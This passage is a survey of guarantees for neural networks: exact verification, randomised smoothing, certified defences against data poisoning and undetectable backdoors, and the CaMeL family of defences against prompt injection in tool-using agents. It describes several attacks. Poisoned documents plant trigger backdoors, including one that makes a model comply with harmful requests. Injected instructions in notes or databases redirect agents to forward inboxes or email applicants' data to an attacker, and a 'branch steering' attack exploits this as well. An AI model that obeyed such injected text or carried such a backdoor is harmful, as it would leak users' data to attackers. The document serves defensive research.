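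On larger networks, Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable as it searches. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits settled the rest. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the worst-case running time is still exponential. Reluplex also had no clear rule for deciding which case to examine first, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019).

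Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex but now uses a different search by default. It adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU rules and tries to reduce this total to zero. If it succeeds, it has found a counterexample. Otherwise, it splits on the neuron it estimates has the largest effect on the total. It also computes linear bounds in every new case, so it combines constraint solving with bound propagation.

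Mixed-integer programming uses general-purpose optimisation software, which handles linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) is an early paper on using it to test robustness. Sälzer and Lange describe how to encode a ReLU with input y, output r and limits l and u:

y = r − s, r ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, r ≤ u·(1 − d), s ≤ −l·d.

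Here d is a switch that must be 0 or 1, and s is the size of the negative part that the ReLU removes. If d = 0, then s = 0 and r = y, so the neuron is active. If d = 1, then r = 0 and the neuron is inactive.

The software usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The constraints then give r ≤ u/(u−l)·(y−l), the same upper line that CROWN uses. In the example, the software would therefore start with a bound of 3 and then branch on the switches, much as a specialised verifier splits on neurons. Tighter values of l and u improve this starting bound. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes l and u with α-CROWN and then gives the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

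### Choosing what to prove

A proof shows only that a network meets its specification, and people can specify the wrong thing. Katz and colleagues tested a property stating that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the ACAS Xu networks should never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option. One network satisfied it and 35 did not. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous instruction. The verifier's counterexamples exposed the mistake in the specification, but if the specification had been too weak, the networks would have passed and nobody would have noticed.

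Verification researchers can reply that a test by attack depends on a specification too. PGD searches the same perturbation ball for a violation of the same condition, so a badly chosen ball makes both results less useful. Writing the condition down at least lets other people criticise it. Checking it can also expose real faults. Another ACAS Xu property required that, if the vertical separation was large and the last instruction was "weak left", the network either repeat that instruction or report "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which one network did neither. This confirmed a discrepancy that had also appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

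Useful specifications also extend well beyond perturbation balls. Wu and colleagues describe how researchers used Marabou to check whether users of Decima, a network that schedules jobs on shared computers, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. They could not for the vast majority of the job profiles examined, but Marabou found violations in some others. Researchers have also used Marabou to find infinite loops in a robot's navigation, by checking whether the robot could start in some position and return to it within a fixed number of steps.

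Verification works in these examples because their inputs and outputs have a clear meaning, such as a distance, a requested amount of memory or a position. In Bollig's example of animal pictures, by contrast, a verifier can check only weaker properties such as robustness. Even for ACAS Xu, the proofs cover only the instructions, not the flight that follows. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with existing proofs about aircraft motion to show that following the instructions prevents collisions.

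## The view that a statistical guarantee is enough

An exact verifier has to follow a network's calculations through every layer, so it needs more computation as the network grows. The statistical approach treats the network as a black box. A program runs the network on many randomly altered inputs, counts the answers and calculates a guarantee from the counts. The guarantee can be false, but the user chooses the highest acceptable chance of that in advance, often 0.1%.

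The argument for accepting this risk is that statistical methods work on larger networks, and a proof about a network too small for its task protects nobody. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that exact methods had not worked on networks with more than about 100,000 neurons, and that theirs was the only kind of certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that exact methods still don't scale to the attention layers of transformers. Some verification researchers have also accepted probabilistic guarantees in order to handle larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the Vanderbilt tool NNV now includes a statistical method for this purpose.

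### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start with any classifier f and build a new one, g, from its votes:

g(x) = the label that f is most likely to give to x + noise.

The noise changes every pixel value independently, by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f gives the winning label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above 1/2, then g gives the same label to every input within Euclidean distance

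R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.16.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of x and takes the most common label as its guess.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. Reusing the first batch would bias the count in favour of the guess.
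3. It computes a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this limit is above 1/2, it puts the limit into the formula and reports the label and radius. Otherwise it abstains.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label, the lower limit is about 98.9% and the radius is 1.145 instead of 1.16.

The theorem holds for any f, but p will be low unless f classifies noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with added noise.

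### Why the theorem holds

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may get a different label. We know only that f gave label A to a share p of the original cloud. Among the classifiers that fit this fact, the proof finds the one that gives label A to the smallest share of the moved cloud.

That classifier gives A to the points that become rarest, relative to how common they were before the move. For a normal distribution, this depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ. The worst classifier is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side the cloud is leaving. To hold a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the share on A's side is

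Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In the example, a move of 0.5 cuts A's share from 99% to about 91%, and a move of 1.0 cuts it to 63%. At 1.16 the share reaches 50%, and A can lose the vote.

No formula that uses only p can guarantee a radius larger than R, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond that distance. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the input changes covered by the guarantee form exactly a Euclidean ball.

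### The dimension problem

Within a Euclidean radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. For a radius of R, an attacker who changes all n values equally can move each by at most R/√n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the radius of 1.16 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 5/255. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius guarantees less than 1/255.

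Taking more samples barely increases the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. With a million copies, all given the same label, the radius would rise only to 4.3σ. Covering the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 on ImageNet requires a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

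Cohen and colleagues reply that larger pictures can withstand more noise. Averaging each four-by-four block of pixels shrinks a 224-pixel-wide picture to 56 pixels and divides the noise by four. A classifier that copes with σ = 0.5 on the small picture could therefore cope with σ = 2 on the large one. R would then grow in proportion to √n, so the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. But this works only if the small picture still shows what the object is. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, tested a standard smoothing method on 250 ImageNet photographs, with a classifier that normally gets 88.6% right. At σ = 2, its accuracy on unattacked photographs was 46.8%.

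### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The theorem allows any base classifier, so f can be a noise-removal program followed by an ordinary classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this design with a specially trained denoiser. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead used a publicly available diffusion model, since these models are trained to recover pictures from noisy versions. The method rescales the noisy picture, gives the diffusion model the noise level, runs it once and classifies the result. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining.

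Later methods use more computation or adapt the classifier. *DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy in ten steps, repeats this 40 times and takes a vote. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) trains the classifier on denoised pictures, except those in which the denoiser seems to have changed the object. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that the denoiser handles badly and trains the classifier on the results. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four Euclidean radii.

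| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| *DensePure* | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* | 71.9% | 60.1% | 39.4% | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

Progress since 2019 is large, but the order of the last three rows is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 photographs, so chance could shift their figures by about nine points either way. *DensePure* reran Carlini and colleagues' method and got 74.0% at radius 0.5 instead of the published 71.1%, and 59.8% at radius 1.0 instead of 54.3%. Part of *DensePure*'s lead over the published figures therefore comes from differences in the test. The 2024 results are more reliable evidence of what smoothing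 can do because they cover 1,000 photographs.

Even the best figure applies only to very small changes. If an attacker alters every pixel value equally, a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet covers a change of only a third of one brightness step per value.

The rows also overstate the methods' performance in practice, because researchers choose the best noise level separately for each radius, while a user has to choose one for all of them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) shows the effect of using a single noise level. With σ = 0.5, a diffusion-based classifier certified 64.4% of photographs at radius 0.5 and none at radius 2.0. With σ = 1.0, it certified 47.8% at radius 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2.0.

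To address this, they use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each picture. The theorem still applies if this choice stays constant throughout the certified ball, which smoothing can also guarantee. The two chances of error add up, so each is limited to half the permitted 0.1%. On ImageNet this gave a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2.0. Compared with using σ = 0.5 for every picture, this lowers accuracy by a few points at small radii but gives some protection at larger ones.

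### Guarantees for language models

Smoothing can be extended to text, which has no pixel values to blur, because the noise doesn't have to be normally distributed. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general version that also covers discrete data, and uses it to defend against attackers who change the labels of training examples. Deciding which changes to a prompt the guarantee should cover is harder, since one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

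*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) considers attacks that add a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a harmful request. Its method, erase-and-check, places a safety filter in front of the language model. To defend against up to 20 tokens added at the end, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version.

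The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds 15 tokens to a request, one of the 21 versions is the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check rejects the prompt, whatever the 15 tokens are. If the filter's output is partly random, erase-and-check is at least as likely to reject the prompt as the filter is to flag the original request.

The guarantee itself needs no sampling. A developer needs statistics only to estimate, from a sample of harmful requests, how many the filter catches. The guarantee doesn't cover a reworded request, a longer addition or a request that the filter misses in its plain form. It also covers only the decision to reject a prompt, not what the language model writes if one gets through.

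Covering tokens inserted anywhere takes far more checks, with 20,876 versions to check for a 50-token prompt with up to three insertions. Each extra check is another chance to wrongly reject a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, because the versions are nearly identical and the errors tend to coincide.

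Gagandeep Singh's group at Illinois certifies the model's answers instead. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (2024), Chaudhary and colleagues define a probability distribution over sets of questions. The questions in each set share a random prefix and differ only in a personal attribute such as gender. They sample sets from this distribution and use an automatic checker to test the model's answers for bias. A standard formula then gives bounds on the probability of an unbiased result at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

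The calculation resembles the one in smoothing. If 50 independent samples all pass, the true pass rate is at least 0.05^(1/50), or about 94%, with 95% confidence. This holds for a model of any size, accessed through any interface, provided the model stays the same and the checker is right. The bound applies to the model's pass rate on prompts from that distribution and doesn't identify any single prompt as safe.

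### The price in computation and accuracy

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a method with deterministic guarantees, calls this kind of computational burden prohibitive. It also argues that a false-certificate rate of up to 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that lowering the rate would require many more samples.

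That last claim is too strong. When the votes are unanimous, cutting the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. With 100,000 samples, the same cut reduces the radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Repeated attempts are a more serious worry, because the permitted error applies to each run separately. If an attacker can request certificates many times, the developer has to divide the permitted error among the requests.

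Certification can also happen before deployment, for a fixed set of test images, and everyday predictions need fewer copies. With 100 copies per photograph, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. This normally requires the network's derivatives, so an outsider who can only send inputs may be unable to use the method.

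Using few copies also lets an attacker make the classifier abstain most of the time on inputs near the edge of the certified ball. There, the correct label may have barely more than half of the votes, and a small sample can't confirm the majority. A spam filter could send such messages to a person, but a car's vision system may have no time for human review.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The classifier that Carlini and colleagues used is 88.6% accurate by itself, but smoothing reduced this to 82.8% in their model for radius 0.5 and 60.0% in their model for radius 2.0. Cohen and colleagues' earlier model for radius 0.5 was only 67% accurate, so better denoisers have recovered part of the loss. But Shpilevskiy and colleagues wrote in 2025 that smoothing could still certify robustness only against small attacks, and that doing so lowered accuracy.

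### Random prompts and chosen prompts

The most fundamental objection is that certificates over distributions of prompts treat the prompts as random, while a real attacker chooses them and can keep sending one that works. Randomised smoothing doesn't have this problem, because the defender draws the random noise after the attacker has chosen the input, and the theorem covers the worst input in the ball.

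A certificate might show that a model answers acceptably on at least 99.9% of prompts from some distribution. The rest may include prompts on which the model fails every time, and an attacker needs only one. The certificate also doesn't cover prompts outside the distribution.

Supporters can include known jailbreaks, and random variations of them, in the distribution, as Chaudhary and colleagues did with some of their prefixes. The certificate then covers a stronger attacker, but still one who picks at random from a list that the defender wrote. An adaptive attacker will look for a jailbreak that isn't on that list.

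A better reply is that many failures don't involve an attacker. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes mainly needs to know how often it makes a serious mistake on notes like its own. A statistical certificate gives that rate with a stated margin of error, and a worst-case guarantee might be unobtainable and unnecessary. Very rare failures still take a lot of testing to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one prompt in a million, a tester needs about three million random prompts without a single failure.

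## The view that software around the model must provide the security

Because an attacker can reuse any prompt that works, some security researchers don't want anything important to depend on the model's answer. They assume that an outsider can fool the model, or has already tampered with it, and they look for guarantees in the ordinary program around it, which decides what the model may read and which of its outputs take effect. Tramèr and Debenedetti have both worked on such systems. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the main reason for not simply adding a second model as a guard. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

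The case is strongest where the program can enforce a rule about actions, such as refusing to send money to any account number that came from an email. The rule holds however clever the attack on the model is. Nobody has to analyse the model's weights to check the rule, so the model's size doesn't matter, and the rule still applies when the developer switches to a newer model. Willison compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers dealt with that problem mainly by keeping commands apart from data, rather than by making databases detect suspicious text.

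### Poisoned training data

One reason to distrust a model is that its developer seldom controls the data it learned from. An attacker can tamper with that data to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Ordinary tests will usually miss a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

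Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of its training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison.

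Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

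The backdoor was supposed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase above 50 as a successful attack. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

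The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the attack worked.

These experiments are good evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute the poison, but they don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and a more complicated one may need more examples. The largest model tested was small by current standards. The experiments also didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

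### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a company that trains a model can plant a backdoor that the customer cannot find by testing. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests it on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

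In their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. One version of the definition lets the tester only send inputs to the classifier, and the other also lets the tester read its weights.

The result for testers who can only send inputs applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message but which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest company adds a component that treats some details of the input as a message and others as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component sets the answer; otherwise, the original classifier does. Without the key, finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original would amount to forging a signature. Even somebody who has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one. The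 proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already depends on.

A tester who can read the weights might notice such a component, so the stronger theorem uses a different construction, which covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which draws part of the model at random and trains only the rest. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws the random numbers from a doctored source. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that nobody can efficiently detect this, even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers, provided that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are as hard as cryptographers believe. They gave a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in random data.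 They didn't prove that anyone can do the same to a deep network or a language model trained in the usual way.

The theorem also limits what verifiers can do. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, and somebody finds an undetectable backdoor for that method. The tampered classifier then has an adversarial example near every input, so a sound verifier can never certify it. If an efficient verifier regularly certified the honest classifier, it could be used to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. So any efficient verifier must usually fail to certify the honest classifier too. A complete verifier could find the difference, but it would take far longer.

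Goldwasser and colleagues suggest disabling backdoors without detecting them. A trainer could prove cryptographically that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, but this takes much more computation than the training. It also doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure. The customer could train the model a little further, but the signature backdoors can survive that. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can work if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that needs larger changes.

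### Certificates by majority vote

A developer who trusts the training procedure but not the data can get a guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) describes the method, which works as follows:

1. A fixed rule, computed from the content of each training item, assigns the item to one of k groups.
2. The developer trains k separate classifiers, one on each group.
3. To classify an input, the program takes a majority vote.

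Adding or removing one training item changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose that label A gets 150 votes and the runner-up, label B, gets 90. In the worst case, each poisoned item moves one vote from A to B and cuts the lead by two. After 29 such items, the count is 121 to 119, and A still wins. After 30, it is 120 to 120. The usual rule, given in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), settles a tie in favour of the label with the lower number, so A might lose. In general, m poisoned items can't change the result as long as

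m < (votes for A − votes for B) / 2.

The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned items contain. An altered item may land in a different group, so each alteration counts as one removal and one addition, and the same lead protects against 14 altered items. The guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data. This assumption may not hold, because a trigger could also work as an ordinary adversarial change.

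On one set of images, *Deep Partition Aggregation* certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training items. On another set, the number was 20. Later improvements have been modest. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) let the groups of training data overlap in a controlled way, which raised the share of certified images by at most about five percentage points.

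Each classifier is trained on only a small part of the data, which is a serious drawback for models that need a lot of it. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes. That would take at least 500 separately trained models, even if they all agreed, each trained on at most 0.2% of the text. Language models also produce long answers, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote on those. The method is practical for a spam filter or a small image classifier, but the developer of a large language model has to accept some risk of tampering.

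### Separating the request from the data

Even an untampered language model has a weakness that matters once it becomes an agent that can call tools such as email or a banking service. The model receives the user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Tramèr says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become quite a bit better at this but are still very far from reliable. Developers can filter what the model reads or train it to ignore injected instructions, but such measures give no guarantee.

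*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given outside content. A quarantined model reads the outside content but has no tools. It returns its results as named placeholders, which the privileged model can pass on without reading.

In 2025, in work published by Google DeepMind, Debenedetti, Tramèr and others turned this idea into a working system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). They had noticed that in Willison's design, an attacker who fools the quarantined model can't add a new action but can change the data that a planned action uses. CaMeL therefore also tracks every piece of data.

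### One request, step by step

One of the designers' examples, which Willison reproduces, is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

The privileged model, or planner, reads only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. The table shows the plan and what the interpreter records.

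| Step in the plan | What carries it out | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | File tool | The text comes from the notes |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The name depends on the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model | The address depends on the notes |
| Fetch the document with that name | File tool | Where the document comes from and who may read it |
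| Send the document to the address | Email tool, after a policy check | Whether the policy allowed the action |

These records are the "capabilities" in the system's name. Each value carries a tag listing its sources and the people allowed to read it, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call based on the action, its inputs and their tags. A sensible policy here would allow the email only if the recipient already has access to the document. Otherwise, the system would ask the user.

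Suppose somebody has edited the notes to include an instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never reads the notes, and none of the five steps forwards the inbox, so the instruction has no effect. A cleverer attacker might get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would stay the same, but in Willison's original design the document would go to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter detects that the address came from the notes and that its owner isn't allowed to read the document, so it stops and asks the user.

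The design also limits the damage from backdoors. An attacker who can write only in documents can't show the planner a trigger, because the planner doesn't read documents. A trigger phrase in the user's own request might make the planner write a bad plan, but the interpreter would still check each action against the policies. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that the policies can block some unsafe actions even when the plan is corrupt. This protection is only partial, since a bad plan could still misuse permitted actions.

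### How AgentDojo scores an agent

The usual test for such systems is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates four settings: an office with email and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. They contain 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security test cases.

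The benchmark reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. After each case, fixed programs inspect the simulated inbox, bank account or calendar to determine the result. Other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but an injected instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

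In 2024, every undefended model completed less than 66% of the tasks, and attacks on the best-performing agents succeeded less than 25% of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they attempted to.

CaMeL's designers said that it "effectively solves" the benchmark. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a test of CaMeL's published code on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, and 195 of the 629 tasks under attack, compared with 356. A competitor ran this test and had to adapt CaMeL's code for it, so the low score may partly reflect the adaptation. Both systems were defended, so the figures don't show how many fewer tasks CaMeL completes than an undefended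 agent would. The 2024 figures don't provide that comparison, because they come from different models.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives a fairer measure of that loss in performance. It adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the adapted version kept at most 57% of the performance of leading undefended agents. Tramèr co-wrote the paper, so this estimate doesn't come from people hostile to the design.

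The zero in the attack column also needs careful interpretation, because many defences do well against AgentDojo's standard attacks but fail against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did find that some defences that restrict an agent's actions still gave protection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark that tests attacks that last across several sessions or are planted in training. The best reason to trust CaMeL against injected instructions is therefore that its design keeps the planner from ever reading them.

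### Who writes the policies

The restriction on data is only as good as its policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. A strict policy interrupts the user with requests for approval, and people who see too many of these start to approve everything. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and says he still hasn't fully worked out the access rules of Amazon's cloud service. He hopes well-chosen default policies and a clear interface will spare ordinary users most of this work.

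Supporters can also point out that CaMeL fixes the plan before any untrusted text arrives, with or without policies. If a policy is missing, an attacker can change the address on a planned email but can't add a bank transfer.

CaMeL's policies are also limited because each one checks a single action at the moment it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts for a company. One rule might require the agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects this only at the end, after all the earlier work is done. Another rule might require the agent to eventually close or escalate every ticket it opens, which no check of a single action can enforce.

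Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before the first action. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states, with a branch for each choice in the plan, and a standard model checker tests whether any path breaks a rule. If one does, the planner receives a description of that path and tries again. The diagram allows loops to repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans, but the check still covers the possible violations. The check covers only the order of actions and the sources of data, so CaMeL still has to check actual values, such as who may read a document, while the plan runs.

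### Requests that nobody can plan in advance

This design can't handle some requests. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the planner needs steps from an email it isn't allowed to read. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. It also affects Fides, a similar system that plans one action at a time but hides the results of earlier actions from the planner. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of information flow in agents, criticises both systems for building in a rigid division between two models.

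One reply is that security requires giving up some tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports that a group from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and other organisations recommends designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Ma and colleagues provide some support for this choice. They found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action, so the requests that CaMeL can't handle are also among the most dangerous. But they add that people typically leave at least some details to the agent, so a strict system will frustrate its users.

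Better planning can recover some of the lost tasks. An agent that uses a screen normally looks at it after every click. In Foerster and colleagues' version, the planner writes in advance what to do in each possible situation, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model then identifies from the screen which situation applies. These plans contain about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five and four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. About half of the steps are fallbacks that don't run.

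### False content

CaMeL keeps a system from following instructions in outside text, but it can't ensure that the text is accurate. If the meeting notes name the wrong document and Bob also has access to that one, the system will send it without violating any policy. A dishonest hotel review can still influence a recommendation.

The problem is worse for agents that use a screen. Foerster and colleagues describe an attack they call branch steering, in which false content leads the agent down a branch that is already in its plan. For example, the plan might include a step to close a cookie notice. If an advertisement looks like that notice, the agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's website. Policies offer little help, because the same click might close a window or delete a file.

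The researchers tried two safeguards. One compares the screenshot with the web page's underlying code, and the other asks an independent model to confirm what the first model reported. They also designed an attack to expose the weakness of each. They concluded that any defence against false content on a screen will be probabilistic, so security against this kind of attack still depends on the model's judgement.

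A defender of this view can answer that people have the same weakness. An honest employee may also believe a forged invoice, so companies limit the damage by restricting what the employee can pay without a second signature. CaMeL supports such restrictions where tools have clear meanings, such as "send email" or "transfer money".

### When agents call other agents

A guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically cover several agents that work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a coordinating agent gives jobs to a database agent and a messaging agent. All three ran CaMeL, without additional policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The database contained an injected instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

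The database agent and the coordinator both treated the instruction as untrusted data, so their plans didn't change. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the injected instruction as trusted text and wrote a plan that sent the applicants' details to Julie and to the attacker. A policy based on where the address came from wouldn't have helped, because the address now appeared to come from the user. A fixed list of permitted recipients could have stopped the email.

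Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions written by a planner, and the other carries values that depend on outside data, with their tags attached. The receiving agent's planner can use these values in its plan but can't read them.

They tested the change on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Ordinary CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it. The separate channels made agents less able to complete their tasks, although the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested.

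## The view that the behaviour of the whole system must be proved

Some researchers want proofs about what happens in the world after an AI acts, such as whether two aircraft avoid colliding after ACAS Xu gives its advice. This requires modelling the world that the AI acts on as well as the AI. CaMeL can stop an agent from sending money to a stranger, and a verifier can prove limits on a network's outputs, but neither covers what happens afterwards.

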